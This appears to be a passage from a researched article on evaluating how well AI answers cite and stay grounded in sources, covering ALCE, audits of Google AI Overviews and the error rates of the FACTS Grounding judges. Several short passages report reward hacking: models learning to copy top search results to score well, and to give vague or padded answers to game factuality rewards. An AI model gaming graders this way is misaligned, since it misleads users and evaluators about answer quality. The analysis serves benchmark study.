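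A citation counts towards precision if it fully supports its sentence. A citation that supports only part of the sentence also counts if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single one does. Recall covers every sentence that makes a claim about the outside world, even an obvious claim, and any such sentence without a citation counts as unsupported. The raters used the "according to" test from AIS.

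The two passages used here are similar to those in Google Cloud's *Titanic* example. Passage A covers the film about the sinking and names its director, James Cameron, and its stars, Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio. Passage B covers only the ship and its record size. A system writes the four sentences below, with five citations.

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
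|---|---|---|---|
| James Cameron directed *Titanic*. | A, B | Yes, by A | A |
| Kate Winslet starred in this film about what was then the largest moving object ever built. | A, B | Yes, by A and B together | A, B |
| Brad Pitt played opposite her. | A | No | None |
| The film won 11 Academy Awards. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. The harmonic mean of the two, called citation F1, is about 55%. The last sentence is true, but it lowers recall because it has no citation for a reader to check.

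Recall and precision each make up for a weakness in the other. A system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that gave a single accurate citation in a long answer would have perfect precision but low recall.

Liu and colleagues had 34 annotators apply these measures to four search assistants in early 2023. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. These products have since changed or disappeared, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. A more lasting finding is that assistants with more precise citations gave answers that people found less useful (a correlation of −0.96, though across only four systems). Liu and colleagues suspect that some assistants copied closely from web pages, which made their citations accurate but left irrelevant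 sentences in their answers.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE. ALCE uses Google's T5 classifier to decide whether the cited passages entail each sentence. For precision, a citation fails if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the remaining citations together support it. Every citation on an unsupported sentence also fails. These rules give the same 60% in the *Titanic* example.

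The rules can give different results when a sentence has three or more citations, because the classifier outputs only yes or no and can't detect partial support. If two passages contain the same necessary half of a claim and a third contains the other half, ALCE counts neither duplicate, while Liu and colleagues would count all three passages. ALCE matched human judgments on 85.1% of recall decisions but only 77.6% of precision decisions.

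Later measures keep the two definitions but apply them differently. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes one proposal that replaces the entailment classifier with a general language model and another that splits each sentence into smaller claims before computing recall and precision.

### Selecting answers with the grader

A developer can also use a classifier that grades answers to improve them, by having the system generate several answers, or find several passages, and keep the one the classifier scores highest. This often helps, but it makes that classifier's score an unreliable measure of the result.

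Choosing answers by the classifier's score favours those it wrongly passes. On AttributionBench, Google's T5 classifier passed an average of 18% of unsupported claims. If a system wrote four unsupported answers to a question and the classifier's mistakes were independent, the classifier would pass at least one 55% of the time (1 − 0.82⁴). The true figure would probably be lower because answers from one model tend to resemble each other. Selection still adds false positives but no false negatives, so the errors no longer cancel as they did for systems A, B and C.

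Gao, Yen and colleagues tested this with ChatGPT. They generated four answers to each question, kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall, and had people judge a sample of the results. ASQA consists of ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers, and ELI5 is the set of Reddit questions also used for GopherCite.

| Dataset and measure | ALCE score before and after selection | Gain | Human score before and after selection | Gain |
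|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA recall | 75.3 → 83.9 | 8.6 | 74.7 → 79.3 | 4.6 |
| ASQA precision | 74.4 → 80.8 | 6.4 | 76.6 → 81.9 | 5.3 |
| ELI5 recall | 52.8 → 63.0 | 10.2 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 8.9 |
| ELI5 precision | 50.4 → 60.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 → 60.6 | 8.2 |

Human evaluation also showed an improvement in every case, but always a smaller one than ALCE's automatic scores showed. For recall on ASQA, the gain in human evaluation was about half the automatic gain. The answers did not become more correct. On the full ASQA test, the share of reference answers they contained went from 40.4% to 40.2%.

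Bohnet and colleagues found much the same when they used AutoAIS to choose among the 50 retrieved paragraphs. Human AIS rose from 65.5% to 71.4% for the retrieve-then-read system and from 55.6% to 59.0% for the post-hoc system. Both human scores were lower than would have been expected from the AutoAIS scores, given the pattern in the other systems. They left the AutoAIS scores for these versions out of their results and urged others to separate using the classifier as a component from using it as a grader.

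In the cross-lingual study by Muller and colleagues, the T5 classifier found a supporting passage for most of the answers that had one. The top-ranked passage supported 25.8% of the system's answers, averaged over five languages. The passage chosen by the classifier supported 36.8%, according to human labels. No selection method could have exceeded 41.3%, because none of the retrieved passages supported the remaining answers.

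Training a model on a classifier's scores can exploit the classifier's flaws much more than using those scores to choose among a few candidates, because the model can learn whatever habits the classifier rewards, such as copying. Gao, Yen and colleagues showed that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it. ALCE also scores fluency and correctness, which would expose this, but a developer who trained on citation scores alone would not have those checks.

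One precaution is to train with one classifier and grade with another. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) describes a system trained with a classifier called AlignScore and graded by a T5 classifier with a different architecture and training data. Citation quality still improved substantially, so the model had not learned only AlignScore's peculiarities. It could still have learned mistakes that both classifiers make, such as overlooking a missing qualifier. Human ratings, which GopherCite used for its final scores, are a stronger check.

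### Audits of deployed citations

Recent audits of Google's AI Overviews show how much the result depends on what the auditor counts. Oumi ran its test for The New York Times in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the hardest questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But The Decoder reports that among the correct answers, the share that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. A measure based only on reference answers would have shown the first change and missed the second.

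Oumi's own AI model, HallOumi, judged whether the pages supported the answers, so these figures include its errors. If the overviews became longer after the upgrade, the added length alone could have made more of them fail.

Jacob Montgomery, Umar Iqbal and Haofei Xu of Washington University in St. Louis ran a larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). They made 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. They divided the overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages (WashU, 2026). About 11% of the claims lacked support or contradicted their sources. The full set is too large for three researchers to have checked by hand, so the 11% figure probably depends on an automated judge as well. The cited websites had higher credibility scores on average than the ordinary first-page results for the same searches,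 so poor sources don't seem to be the main explanation.

The 11% failure rate for claims may be consistent with Oumi's 56% for answers, because even when 89% of claims are supported, most answers can contain at least one that a reader could not verify from the cited pages. The Washington University figures work out to roughly 13 claims per overview. If each claim had an 89% chance of being supported, independently of the others, only about 22% of overviews would have support for every claim (0.89¹³). In practice, unsupported claims probably cluster in the worst overviews, so the share with full support would be higher. The audits also used different questions and judging methods, so their results can't be compared directly.

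## How FACTS Grounding turns a response into a score

Google DeepMind and Google Research launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024 as a leaderboard on Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions. Unlike separate audits, a leaderboard gives every model the same prompts and judges. Models don't have to search for sources, because each prompt contains a document and a request to answer using only that document.

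### The test set

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 860 public prompts and 859 private ones. Each prompt contains an instruction to use only the document provided, the document itself, and a request that the document can answer. The document comes from the web and can also be a set of reviews. A person wrote each request for the benchmark. In one prompt, the document is an article about robots that clean skyscraper windows, and a user whose sister lives in New York asks how the robots work and what they mean for the people who do the job now.

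According to Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), 29% of the documents are medical and 22% are legal. The rest concern technology, finance and retail. About 32% of the requests are for particular facts, and 30% are to find and summarize information.

The documents can be as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 20,000 words, but the mean is only 2,500 tokens, or about 1,600 words. Microsoft researchers who reused the medical prompts kept only those under 5,000 tokens, which left 219 (Corbeil, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Medical Red Teaming Protocol of Language Models*). If medicine makes up 29% of the public half, those 219 are nearly nine in ten of its medical prompts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can stay faithful to a very long document.

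The people who wrote the requests had to avoid tasks that required mathematics, logical reasoning, expert knowledge or creative writing, as well as questions about a document's tone or its author's intentions. Jacovi and colleagues checked every prompt by hand and discarded those that broke the rules, along with scanned documents that software had turned into unreadable text.

These exclusions make the test easier than much office work, though no model scored above 84% at launch. For example, a model may have to find the reasons for a fall in a company's revenue, but it shouldn't have to calculate the size of the fall from two figures. AIS does allow simple arithmetic. The exclusions also make failures easier to interpret, because a model that fails has probably misread the document or added something to it, and they make judging easier, because the judge mostly has to find a matching passage.

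### Could models have seen the test before?

Because the documents come from the web, models may have been trained on them. Jacovi and colleagues give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

They argue first that the requests and instructions are new, even if the documents are not. This was true at launch, but Google released the public half the same day, and anyone can download it with the judges' instructions from Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) changed the judges but kept the prompts, so newer models could have been trained on them. The download has no model answers to memorize, but a developer could still generate responses to the public prompts, grade them with the published instructions and train on the ones that pass.

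The second argument is that pre-training doesn't teach a model to rely only on the provided document, especially when the document conflicts with what the model has learned. But a judge can't tell whether a claim came from the document or from the model's training. If a model has memorized the article about window-cleaning robots, claims it reproduces from memory will match the document and count as grounded. Memorization probably gives only a small advantage, since every model has the document in its prompt.

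Jacovi and colleagues also argue that comparing the leading models is fair because all of them have trained on large amounts of web text. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because developers collect different data and stop collecting on different dates. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge these differences when they explain the design of a related benchmark for web search.

The private half is better protection. A model trained on the public prompts should score higher on them than on the private ones. However, two models showed such a gap from the start. Averaged over the three judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the public prompts and 76.9% on the private ones, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% and 70.9%. For the other seven models, the two halves differed by about two points at most. Google had not yet released the public prompts, so training on the released set can't explain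 the Claude results. A similar gap in a newer model would be a reason to suspect such training, but not proof. The headline score also averages the two halves, so a model that gained ten points on the public half by training on it would still rise by five points overall.

### From sentences to a verdict

A judge model receives the request, the document and the response. Two of the three judges use the same template, in which they give each sentence of the response one of four labels. The template includes a short example in which the whole document is "Apples are red fruits. Bananas are yellow fruits."

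| Sentence in the response | Label | Excerpt the judge supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Apples are red. | Supported | Apples are red fruits. |
| Bananas are green. | Contradictory | Bananas are yellow fruits. |
| Bananas are cheaper than apples. | Unsupported | None |
| Enjoy your fruit! | Needs no support | None |

One contradictory or unsupported sentence makes the whole response inaccurate. Correcting the colour of the bananas would not make this response accurate, because it would still include a claim about prices, which the document doesn't mention. That claim may well be true, but it counts against the response as much as the error about colour does. Jacovi and colleagues cite AIS for this standard of faithfulness, and whole-output AIS ratings work the same way.

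Under the template, the judge must be very strict. The excerpt must support the entire sentence, so a sentence with one correct fact and one invented fact should fail. The judge can combine several excerpts, so a claim like the one about Kate Winslet and the record-breaking ship can pass with support from two places. The judge may use outside knowledge only if it is "truly trivial".

Greetings, questions, disclaimers and opinions need no support, but judges may disagree about what counts as an opinion. If a response about energy calls wind power the most attractive option, one judge might treat this as an opinion while another looks for it in the document. It is also unclear how judges should treat facts from the user's request. The benchmark's definition allows a response to draw on anything in the prompt, so it could repeat the user's statement that their sister lives in New York. But under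 the template, the judge is supposed to compare each sentence with the document.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o use this template. The third judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, uses a simpler one, in which it marks each sentence accurate or inaccurate and then gives a verdict on the whole response. It doesn't have to supply excerpts, and its template has no separate label for remarks such as "Enjoy your fruit!" For each judge, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven templates and chose the one whose results best matched human labels.

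The model under test provides no citations. In the template with excerpts, the judge finds the supporting passage itself, and the excerpt is used only for grading. GopherCite had to choose its own quotation, but a model on the FACTS leaderboard gets credit for a claim that has support anywhere in the document, even though a user may have to search 20,000 words to find that support.

One of the rejected templates was closer to GopherCite's test. The judge first labelled the sentences and picked excerpts. In a second step, it received only a sentence and its excerpt and checked whether the excerpt supported the sentence. Jacovi and colleagues dropped this template because its verdicts agreed less well with the human labels. Some of the disagreement could reflect poor excerpts instead of unsupported responses, since a person may have found support in the full document when the judge had chosen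 an incomplete excerpt.

### Three separate votes

Models tend to favour their own writing, so the benchmark uses judges from three companies. The score is the average of the three judges' pass rates, so a response that two judges pass and one fails in effect counts as two-thirds of a point. AIS and GopherCite instead used the majority verdict of their raters.

The average doesn't show whether the judges objected to the same responses. Suppose each of the three judges passes 80 out of 100 responses, which gives a FACTS score of 80%. If they all fail the same 20, a majority vote would also give 80%. If each fails a different 20, a majority vote would give 100%, because no response has more than one vote against it, but only 40 responses would have the approval of all three judges.

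### Catching evasive answers

A score based on grounding alone would favor responses that say as little as possible. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, the document is a research report on renewable energy with statistics and case studies, and the user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy. The response is that wind energy is good because it is "renewable and clean", but "has some challenges too". The response is grounded because nothing in it goes beyond the document, but it leaves out all the specific points the user wanted.

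Models can learn to write like this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model trained only to make a high share of its claims correct learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact gets the same perfect score as an answer with 50, and is much easier to produce. Rewarding detail as well created another problem. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues eventually used a reward that combined accuracy, the number of correct facts and the quality of the answer compared with another model's.

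As a simpler safeguard, FACTS Grounding has the same three models judge whether each response is eligible, meaning that it sufficiently answers the request. Each judge lists the user's instructions in order of importance and checks whether the response follows them, using a second response as a baseline. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. A response is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. Ineligible responses count as inaccurate, however well grounded they are.

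Each judge's vote counts for a third of the grounding score, but a response is ruled ineligible only if all three judges agree. Jacovi and colleagues wanted the benchmark to concentrate on grounding and remove only the worst answers. The rule is lenient. In their own test, GPT-4o, one of the three judges, caught only about a fifth of the ineligible responses, so the rule could not have caught more than that.

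The eligibility judges also receive the request without the document, because this version agreed better with the researchers' human labels. A judge can flag "some challenges" as too vague, but it can't check what the response has left out. According to Jacovi and colleagues, the renewable energy report would probably cover cost, suitable locations and effects on wildlife. A response that discussed cost in detail and ignored the other two might look complete to someone who hadn't read the report. The baseline response could help if it included the missing points.

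Both checks may miss formatting errors. One prompt's instruction requires sections with headings, and exactly three bullet points in each explanation. The dataset stores this instruction separately from the request, so a judge given only the request couldn't check for the bullet points.

At launch, disqualification lowered the models' average scores by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped the most, falling from first place to second behind Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental.

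### Calculating the final score

For *N* prompts, let *g*ᵢⱼ be 1 if judge *j* finds response *i* grounded, and 0 if not. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the response is eligible and 0 if all three judges have rejected it. The score from judge *j* is then

*S*ⱼ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *e*ᵢ*g*ᵢⱼ.

Each model has six of these scores, from three judges on two sets of prompts. The table gives the scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental, which led the first leaderboard.

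| Judge | Public prompts | Private prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.8% | 86.3% |

The final score is their mean:

(86.4 + 77.4 + 84.8 + 89.3 + 77.2 + 86.3) / 6 = 83.6.

When Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o judged the same responses to the private prompts, the share that Gemini passed was 12 percentage points higher. By comparison, the final scores of the five best models were less than five points apart. A model's score therefore depends heavily on which judges are used, but its ranking depends on them less.

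Jacovi and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of ±1.8 points for the 83.6% score. The usual formula for a proportion gives the same margin with *n* = 1,719. Like GopherCite's intervals, this one does not account for errors in the judging.

### Why longer responses score lower

Under the all-or-nothing rule, longer responses are more likely to fail, as they are in whole-output AIS ratings. If each claim has a 99% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, a response with 20 claims passes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A model can therefore score 83.6% even if far fewer than 16.4% of its claims lack support.

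| Claims in the response | Pass rate if 99% of claims are grounded | Pass rate if 98% are grounded |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% |

A model can therefore score lower than another even if a smaller share of its claims is unsupported. Suppose one model writes ten claims per response and 98.5% of them are grounded, while another writes 30 and 99.2% are grounded. The first model's responses pass 86% of the time and the second's 79%, although the second model's claims are unsupported only about half as often.

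The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They had GPT-4o write biographies from memory, divided them into small facts and checked each one. A fact was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), but an error had no clear effect on facts further on. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation within a response.

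Errors can also cluster in particular responses, because some documents are harder than others. Zhao and colleagues measured errors relative to each biography's own average, so their correlation would not reflect this. Suppose that every claim is grounded on 90% of prompts, and that only 90% of claims are grounded on the rest. Overall, 99% of claims are still grounded, but 91% of 20-claim responses pass, instead of the 82% given by the simple calculation. That calculation probably exaggerates the effect of length, since real prompts vary in difficulty.

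Claims in longer responses may also be less accurate. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in biographies of about 500 words. They concluded that GPT-4o was running out of facts it could state reliably. That explanation applies less to FACTS Grounding, where the document supplies the facts, though a model could still run out of relevant material and add claims that aren't in the document.

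The 2026 paper *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* found a similar pattern in a small experiment with answers based on documents. Across 150 examples, longer answers had lower faithfulness scores (a correlation of −0.40). The paper attributes this to longer answers having more claims that a judge could reject. That would explain lower scores under an all-or-nothing rule. But if faithfulness is the share of claims that are supported, as it usually is in such tests, extra claims lower the score only if they are less likely to be supported than the others. The correlation also can't show whether length caused the errors or whether harder questions led to both longer answers and more errors.

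Some FACTS prompts lead models to write longer responses than the question needs. For example, the instruction about sections and bullet points accompanies the request "which famous economists are mentioned?" A list of names would answer it, but the required format makes the model write several sentences about each person, each of which could make the response fail.

Corbeil and colleagues reduced this penalty when they reused the medical prompts. They had GPT-4 label each sentence and reported the percentage of sentences with each label. The leaderboard's all-or-nothing rule is closer to how GopherCite's raters judged answers.

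## How accurate the FACTS judges are

FACTS Grounding scores reflect the judges' mistakes as well as the tested models'. Before the launch, Jacovi and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on a private set of prompts and responses. Even with the best prompt templates, the judges passed between a third and just over half of the responses that people had marked ungrounded.

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected | Accuracy |
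|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% (35 of 62) | 5% (18 of 344) | 87.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% (28 of 62) | 11% (39 of 344) | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 32% (20 of 62) | 17% (59 of 344) | 80.5% |

The counts are inferred from the published percentages. The paper reports 402 responses and a grounded-to-ungrounded ratio of 87 to 13, which would mean about 52 ungrounded responses. But no whole number out of 52 gives Gemini's published rate of 56.45% (29 gives 55.8%, and 30 gives 57.7%). A set of 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded responses reproduces every figure in the table, so the true total was probably 406 and the ratio 85 to 15. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.

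GPT-4o was the strictest judge, rejecting 101 responses, but people had marked only 42 of those as ungrounded.

### How far to trust the error rates

The set contains only 62 ungrounded responses, so the share that each judge wrongly passed is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 44% to 68% for Gemini, 33% to 57% for Claude and 22% to 45% for GPT-4o. The published rates probably also make the judges look slightly more accurate than they are, because Jacovi and colleagues used this same set to choose the best of seven templates for each judge and did not report a further test on fresh responses.

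The human labels could also be wrong. Jacovi and colleagues call them "golden labels" but do not report how many people judged each response or how often they agreed. An extra judge who reviewed disputed sentences from TREC 2024 agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human assessor. Such errors matter most for the smaller class, which here is the ungrounded responses. If people had wrongly failed 5% of the responses that were really grounded, about 18 of the 62 responses labeled ungrounded would actually be grounded, and Gemini would have been right to pass nearly all of them. Its false positive rate would then fall from 56% to about 41%, which is still high.

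Raw accuracy is as misleading here as it was for the entailment classifiers. With one of the rejected templates, GPT-4o wrongly labeled 61 of the 62 ungrounded responses as grounded, but its accuracy was still 83.7%, higher than the 80.5% it achieved with the chosen template.

Jacovi and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. F1 for the ungrounded class is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's rejections that were correct and the share of ungrounded responses that it rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for the grounded class, so the 62 ungrounded responses count as much as the 344 grounded ones. A program that passed every response would score 46 out of 100. The three chosen combinations scored between 69.7 and 71.5.

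Macro-F1 doesn't necessarily pick the best judge for a leaderboard, though. The gap between a judge's pass rates for grounded and ungrounded responses determines how well a score separates good models from bad ones. With the template chosen for it, Claude passed 89% of the grounded responses and 45% of the ungrounded ones, a gap of 44 percentage points. With another template, which asked about each short span of the response in a separate prompt, it passed 78% and 21%, a gap of 57 points. The chosen template scored slightly higher on macro-F1, 70.2 to 68.9, and needs just one prompt per response.

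### How judge errors compress the scores

Let *t* be the share of a model's responses that are really grounded. A judge passes most of these, but also some of the rest, so the expected score is

observed score = (1 − false negative rate) × *t* + false positive rate × (1 − *t*).

On average, the three judges mark 11.2% of grounded responses as ungrounded (false negatives) and 44.6% of ungrounded responses as grounded (false positives). If 87% of a model's responses are grounded, its expected score is 0.888 × 0.87 + 0.446 × 0.13, or about 83%. If 70% are grounded, the expected score is about 76%. The share of ungrounded responses more than doubles, from 13% to 30%, but the score drops by less than eight points.

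| Responses really grounded | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 89% | 83% | 89% |
| 87% | 90% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| 70% | 83% | 76% | 68% | 76% |
| 50% | 76% | 67% | 58% | 67% |
| 0% | 56% | 45% | 32% | 45% |

Every possible score therefore falls between 45% and 89%, and each point of real difference between two models becomes about 0.44 points on the leaderboard. The table also explains much of the disagreement between judges. At 87%, Gemini's expected pass rate is about 13 points higher than GPT-4o's, close to the 12-point gap between their scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental on the private prompts.

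In principle, the formula can be reversed to recover the true rate:

*t* = (observed score − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate).

Before disqualifications, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 85.8% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 62.1%. Applying the formula gives true rates of about 93% and 40%, which widens the gap from 24 points to 54. It also more than doubles the margin of error, from about ±2 points to between ±4 and ±5, even without allowing for uncertainty in the judges' error rates.

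These corrected figures shouldn't be taken literally, because they assume that the judges make mistakes at the same rates on every model's responses. If that were true, judge errors would shrink the differences between models without changing their ranking, except by chance. There are several reasons to doubt this assumption.

A longer response gives the judge more supported sentences to reject by mistake, so the judge's false negative rate would probably be higher for a model that writes long, accurate responses than for one that writes short, accurate ones.

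The chance that a judge passes an unsupported response also depends on how many errors the response contains. If a judge independently missed each unsupported sentence 56% of the time, it would pass 56% of responses with one such sentence but only about 18% of responses with three (0.56³). Weak models that make several errors per response would therefore get less undeserved credit than the table implies, and their scores would be less compressed.

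Strong models could benefit from the opposite effect if their remaining errors are subtle ones, such as missing qualifiers. Jacovi and colleagues don't identify the models that wrote the validation responses or give error rates for each model, so nobody can correct each leaderboard entry separately.

### Judges that grade their own responses

Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as judges and were also ranked on the first leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues found that models generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by 3.23% on average. They don't explain how they calculated this figure.

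A rough version is possible from the scores before disqualification, averaged over the public and private prompts.

| Model that wrote the responses | Judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.0% | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.4% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

Gemini's 90.0% for itself is weak evidence of self-preference, because it gave every model high scores. A fairer comparison is between the three scores that models gave themselves, which average 82.9%, and the other six, which average 80.9%. Each judge and each judged model accounts for a third of the scores in both groups, so differences in leniency and quality cancel out. Models therefore scored themselves about two points higher, somewhat less than the published figure.

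Claude showed the clearest preference for its own responses, scoring them 1.4 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro's, while the other two judges scored them below. GPT-4o scored Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses slightly higher than its own. An average over only three models could easily mask differences like these.

Using three judges reduces the effect of any one judge's bonus, so a bonus of 3.23 points from one judge adds about 1.1 points to the average. That is still enough to matter, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o finished within 1.2 points of one another. But all three received a bonus, so the bonuses probably distorted comparisons with other companies' models more than comparisons among the three.

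### The judges of evasive responses

The judges did worse at deciding whether a response was eligible. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on 450 responses with human labels. They published "positive" and "negative" error rates but didn't say whether "positive" meant eligible or ineligible. The percentages are consistent with 150 positives and 300 negatives.

The positives must be the ineligible responses. If they were the eligible ones, Claude would have rejected 63% of eligible responses, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Even with the least possible overlap, all three would have rejected the same 17% of eligible responses, and the leaderboard would have disqualified them. But disqualification lowered no model's average score by more than 2.9 points.

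| Judge | Ineligible responses caught | Eligible responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37% (56 of 150) | 16% (49 of 300) | 68.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% (39 of 150) | 12% (37 of 300) | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 19% (29 of 150) | 5% (16 of 300) | 69.6% |

A program that found every response eligible would have been 66.7% accurate, so the judges were barely more accurate than no filter. Requiring all three to agree before disqualifying a response limits wrongful disqualifications to at most the 5% of good responses that GPT-4o flags, but it also lets most evasive responses through. If the judges' verdicts were independent, all three would catch only about 2% of ineligible responses (0.37 × 0.26 × 0.19). Their verdicts probably overlap more than independent verdicts would, so the true share is likely higher.

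Showing the judges the document made them more reluctant to object. Gemini then caught only 8% of the ineligible responses and GPT-4o 11%.

With a filter this weak, a model trained to give brief, noncommittal answers would probably gain more from avoiding ungrounded claims than it would lose from being disqualified.

### New judges for the second version

Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version of FACTS Grounding on 9 December 2025, as part of a wider suite that also tests models on image questions, recall from memory and web search. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the second version replaces the original benchmark. Cheng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judging template. The score is now the average of the two judges' pass rates.

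Cheng and colleagues tested candidate judges on 320 new responses with human labels. The published ratio of grounded to ungrounded responses is 79 to 19, which doesn't add up to 100, but the other figures fit 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded responses. The table shows the old judges, the new ones, and GPT-5 with the old template.

| Judge | Template | Ungrounded responses passed | Grounded responses rejected | All responses passed |
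|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 85% | 1% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Old | 72% | 21% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | Old | 71% | 12% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | Old | 72% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-5 | New | 32% | 27% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 51% | 17% | 77% |

On the same 320 responses, the new judges wrongly passed 51% and 32% of the ungrounded ones, while the old judges passed between 71% and 85%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 72% of the ungrounded responses, almost as high as its 79% for the grounded ones. In their own validation, the old judges had wrongly passed 56%, 45% and 32% of ungrounded responses, about the same as the new judges' rates here, but that set was much easier.

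The old judges' error rates therefore changed greatly between sets of responses, which is direct evidence against treating a judge's error rates as fixed. A likely reason is that newer models make subtler mistakes, but Cheng and colleagues don't identify the models that wrote the responses. They also don't say whether "the old template" for Claude was the one it used on the first leaderboard, which differed from the other judges' templates.

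The wording of the template mattered as much as the choice of model. With the old template, GPT-5 passed 72% of ungrounded responses, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The "slightly modified" template cut this to 32%, but it also raised the share of grounded responses that GPT-5 rejected from 7% to 27%. The paper doesn't print the new template, so readers can't tell which change made GPT-5 stricter.

The evidence for choosing these judges is also weak. Their macro-F1 scores were 65.3 and 65.2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.9 with the old template. Because only 68 responses were ungrounded, a difference that small could be chance. The results also list Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old template twice, with macro-F1 scores of 63.4 and 54.8. At least one row may be mislabeled, or the same model may have given quite different results on separate runs.

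The last column of the table shows how changing the judges affects a score. People found 78.8% of the 320 responses grounded. The old judges passed 85.9% of them on average, about seven points too many, and the new judges passed 70.3%, more than eight points too few. The new judges are better at telling grounded responses from ungrounded ones, but their average pass rate is no closer to the human figure.

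### Scores under the new judges

Cheng and colleagues scored 15 models. The table gives the grounding results for nine of them.

| Model | Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% |

Most of these scores have a margin of about ±2 points. The margins for Claude 4.5 Opus and o4 mini are wider, at ±3.3 and ±3.0, which is consistent with scoring those models on only about half of the prompts.

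Newer models sometimes scored lower on grounding than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored five points lower, despite having the highest average across the whole suite, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. These differences are too large to come from the choice of test prompts. They could reflect real changes in how closely the models keep to a document, or changes in the length and style of their responses that affect the judges.

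Some of the same models also have scores from before the change of judges. LLM Stats, which collects developers' self-reported results, lists Google DeepMind's figures of 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the new judges, Pro scored 74.2% and Flash 69.9%, drops of 13.6 and 15.4 points. The preview may have differed a little from the model that Cheng and colleagues tested, but the change of judges alone can explain a drop of this size. At the error rates found in the 320 responses, a model with 87% of its responses grounded would score about 87% from the old panel and 73% from the new one. Anyone who compared a 2024 score with a 2026 score without noticing the change would conclude that models had become much less faithful to their documents.

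The new error rates also limit how high a model can score. If they applied equally to every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, because the judges would wrongly reject the rest. A model with no grounded responses would score about 42%. Cheng and colleagues cite the best model's 69% average across the suite as evidence of considerable room for progress, but on the grounding test, judge errors account for part of the gap between a model's score and 100%.

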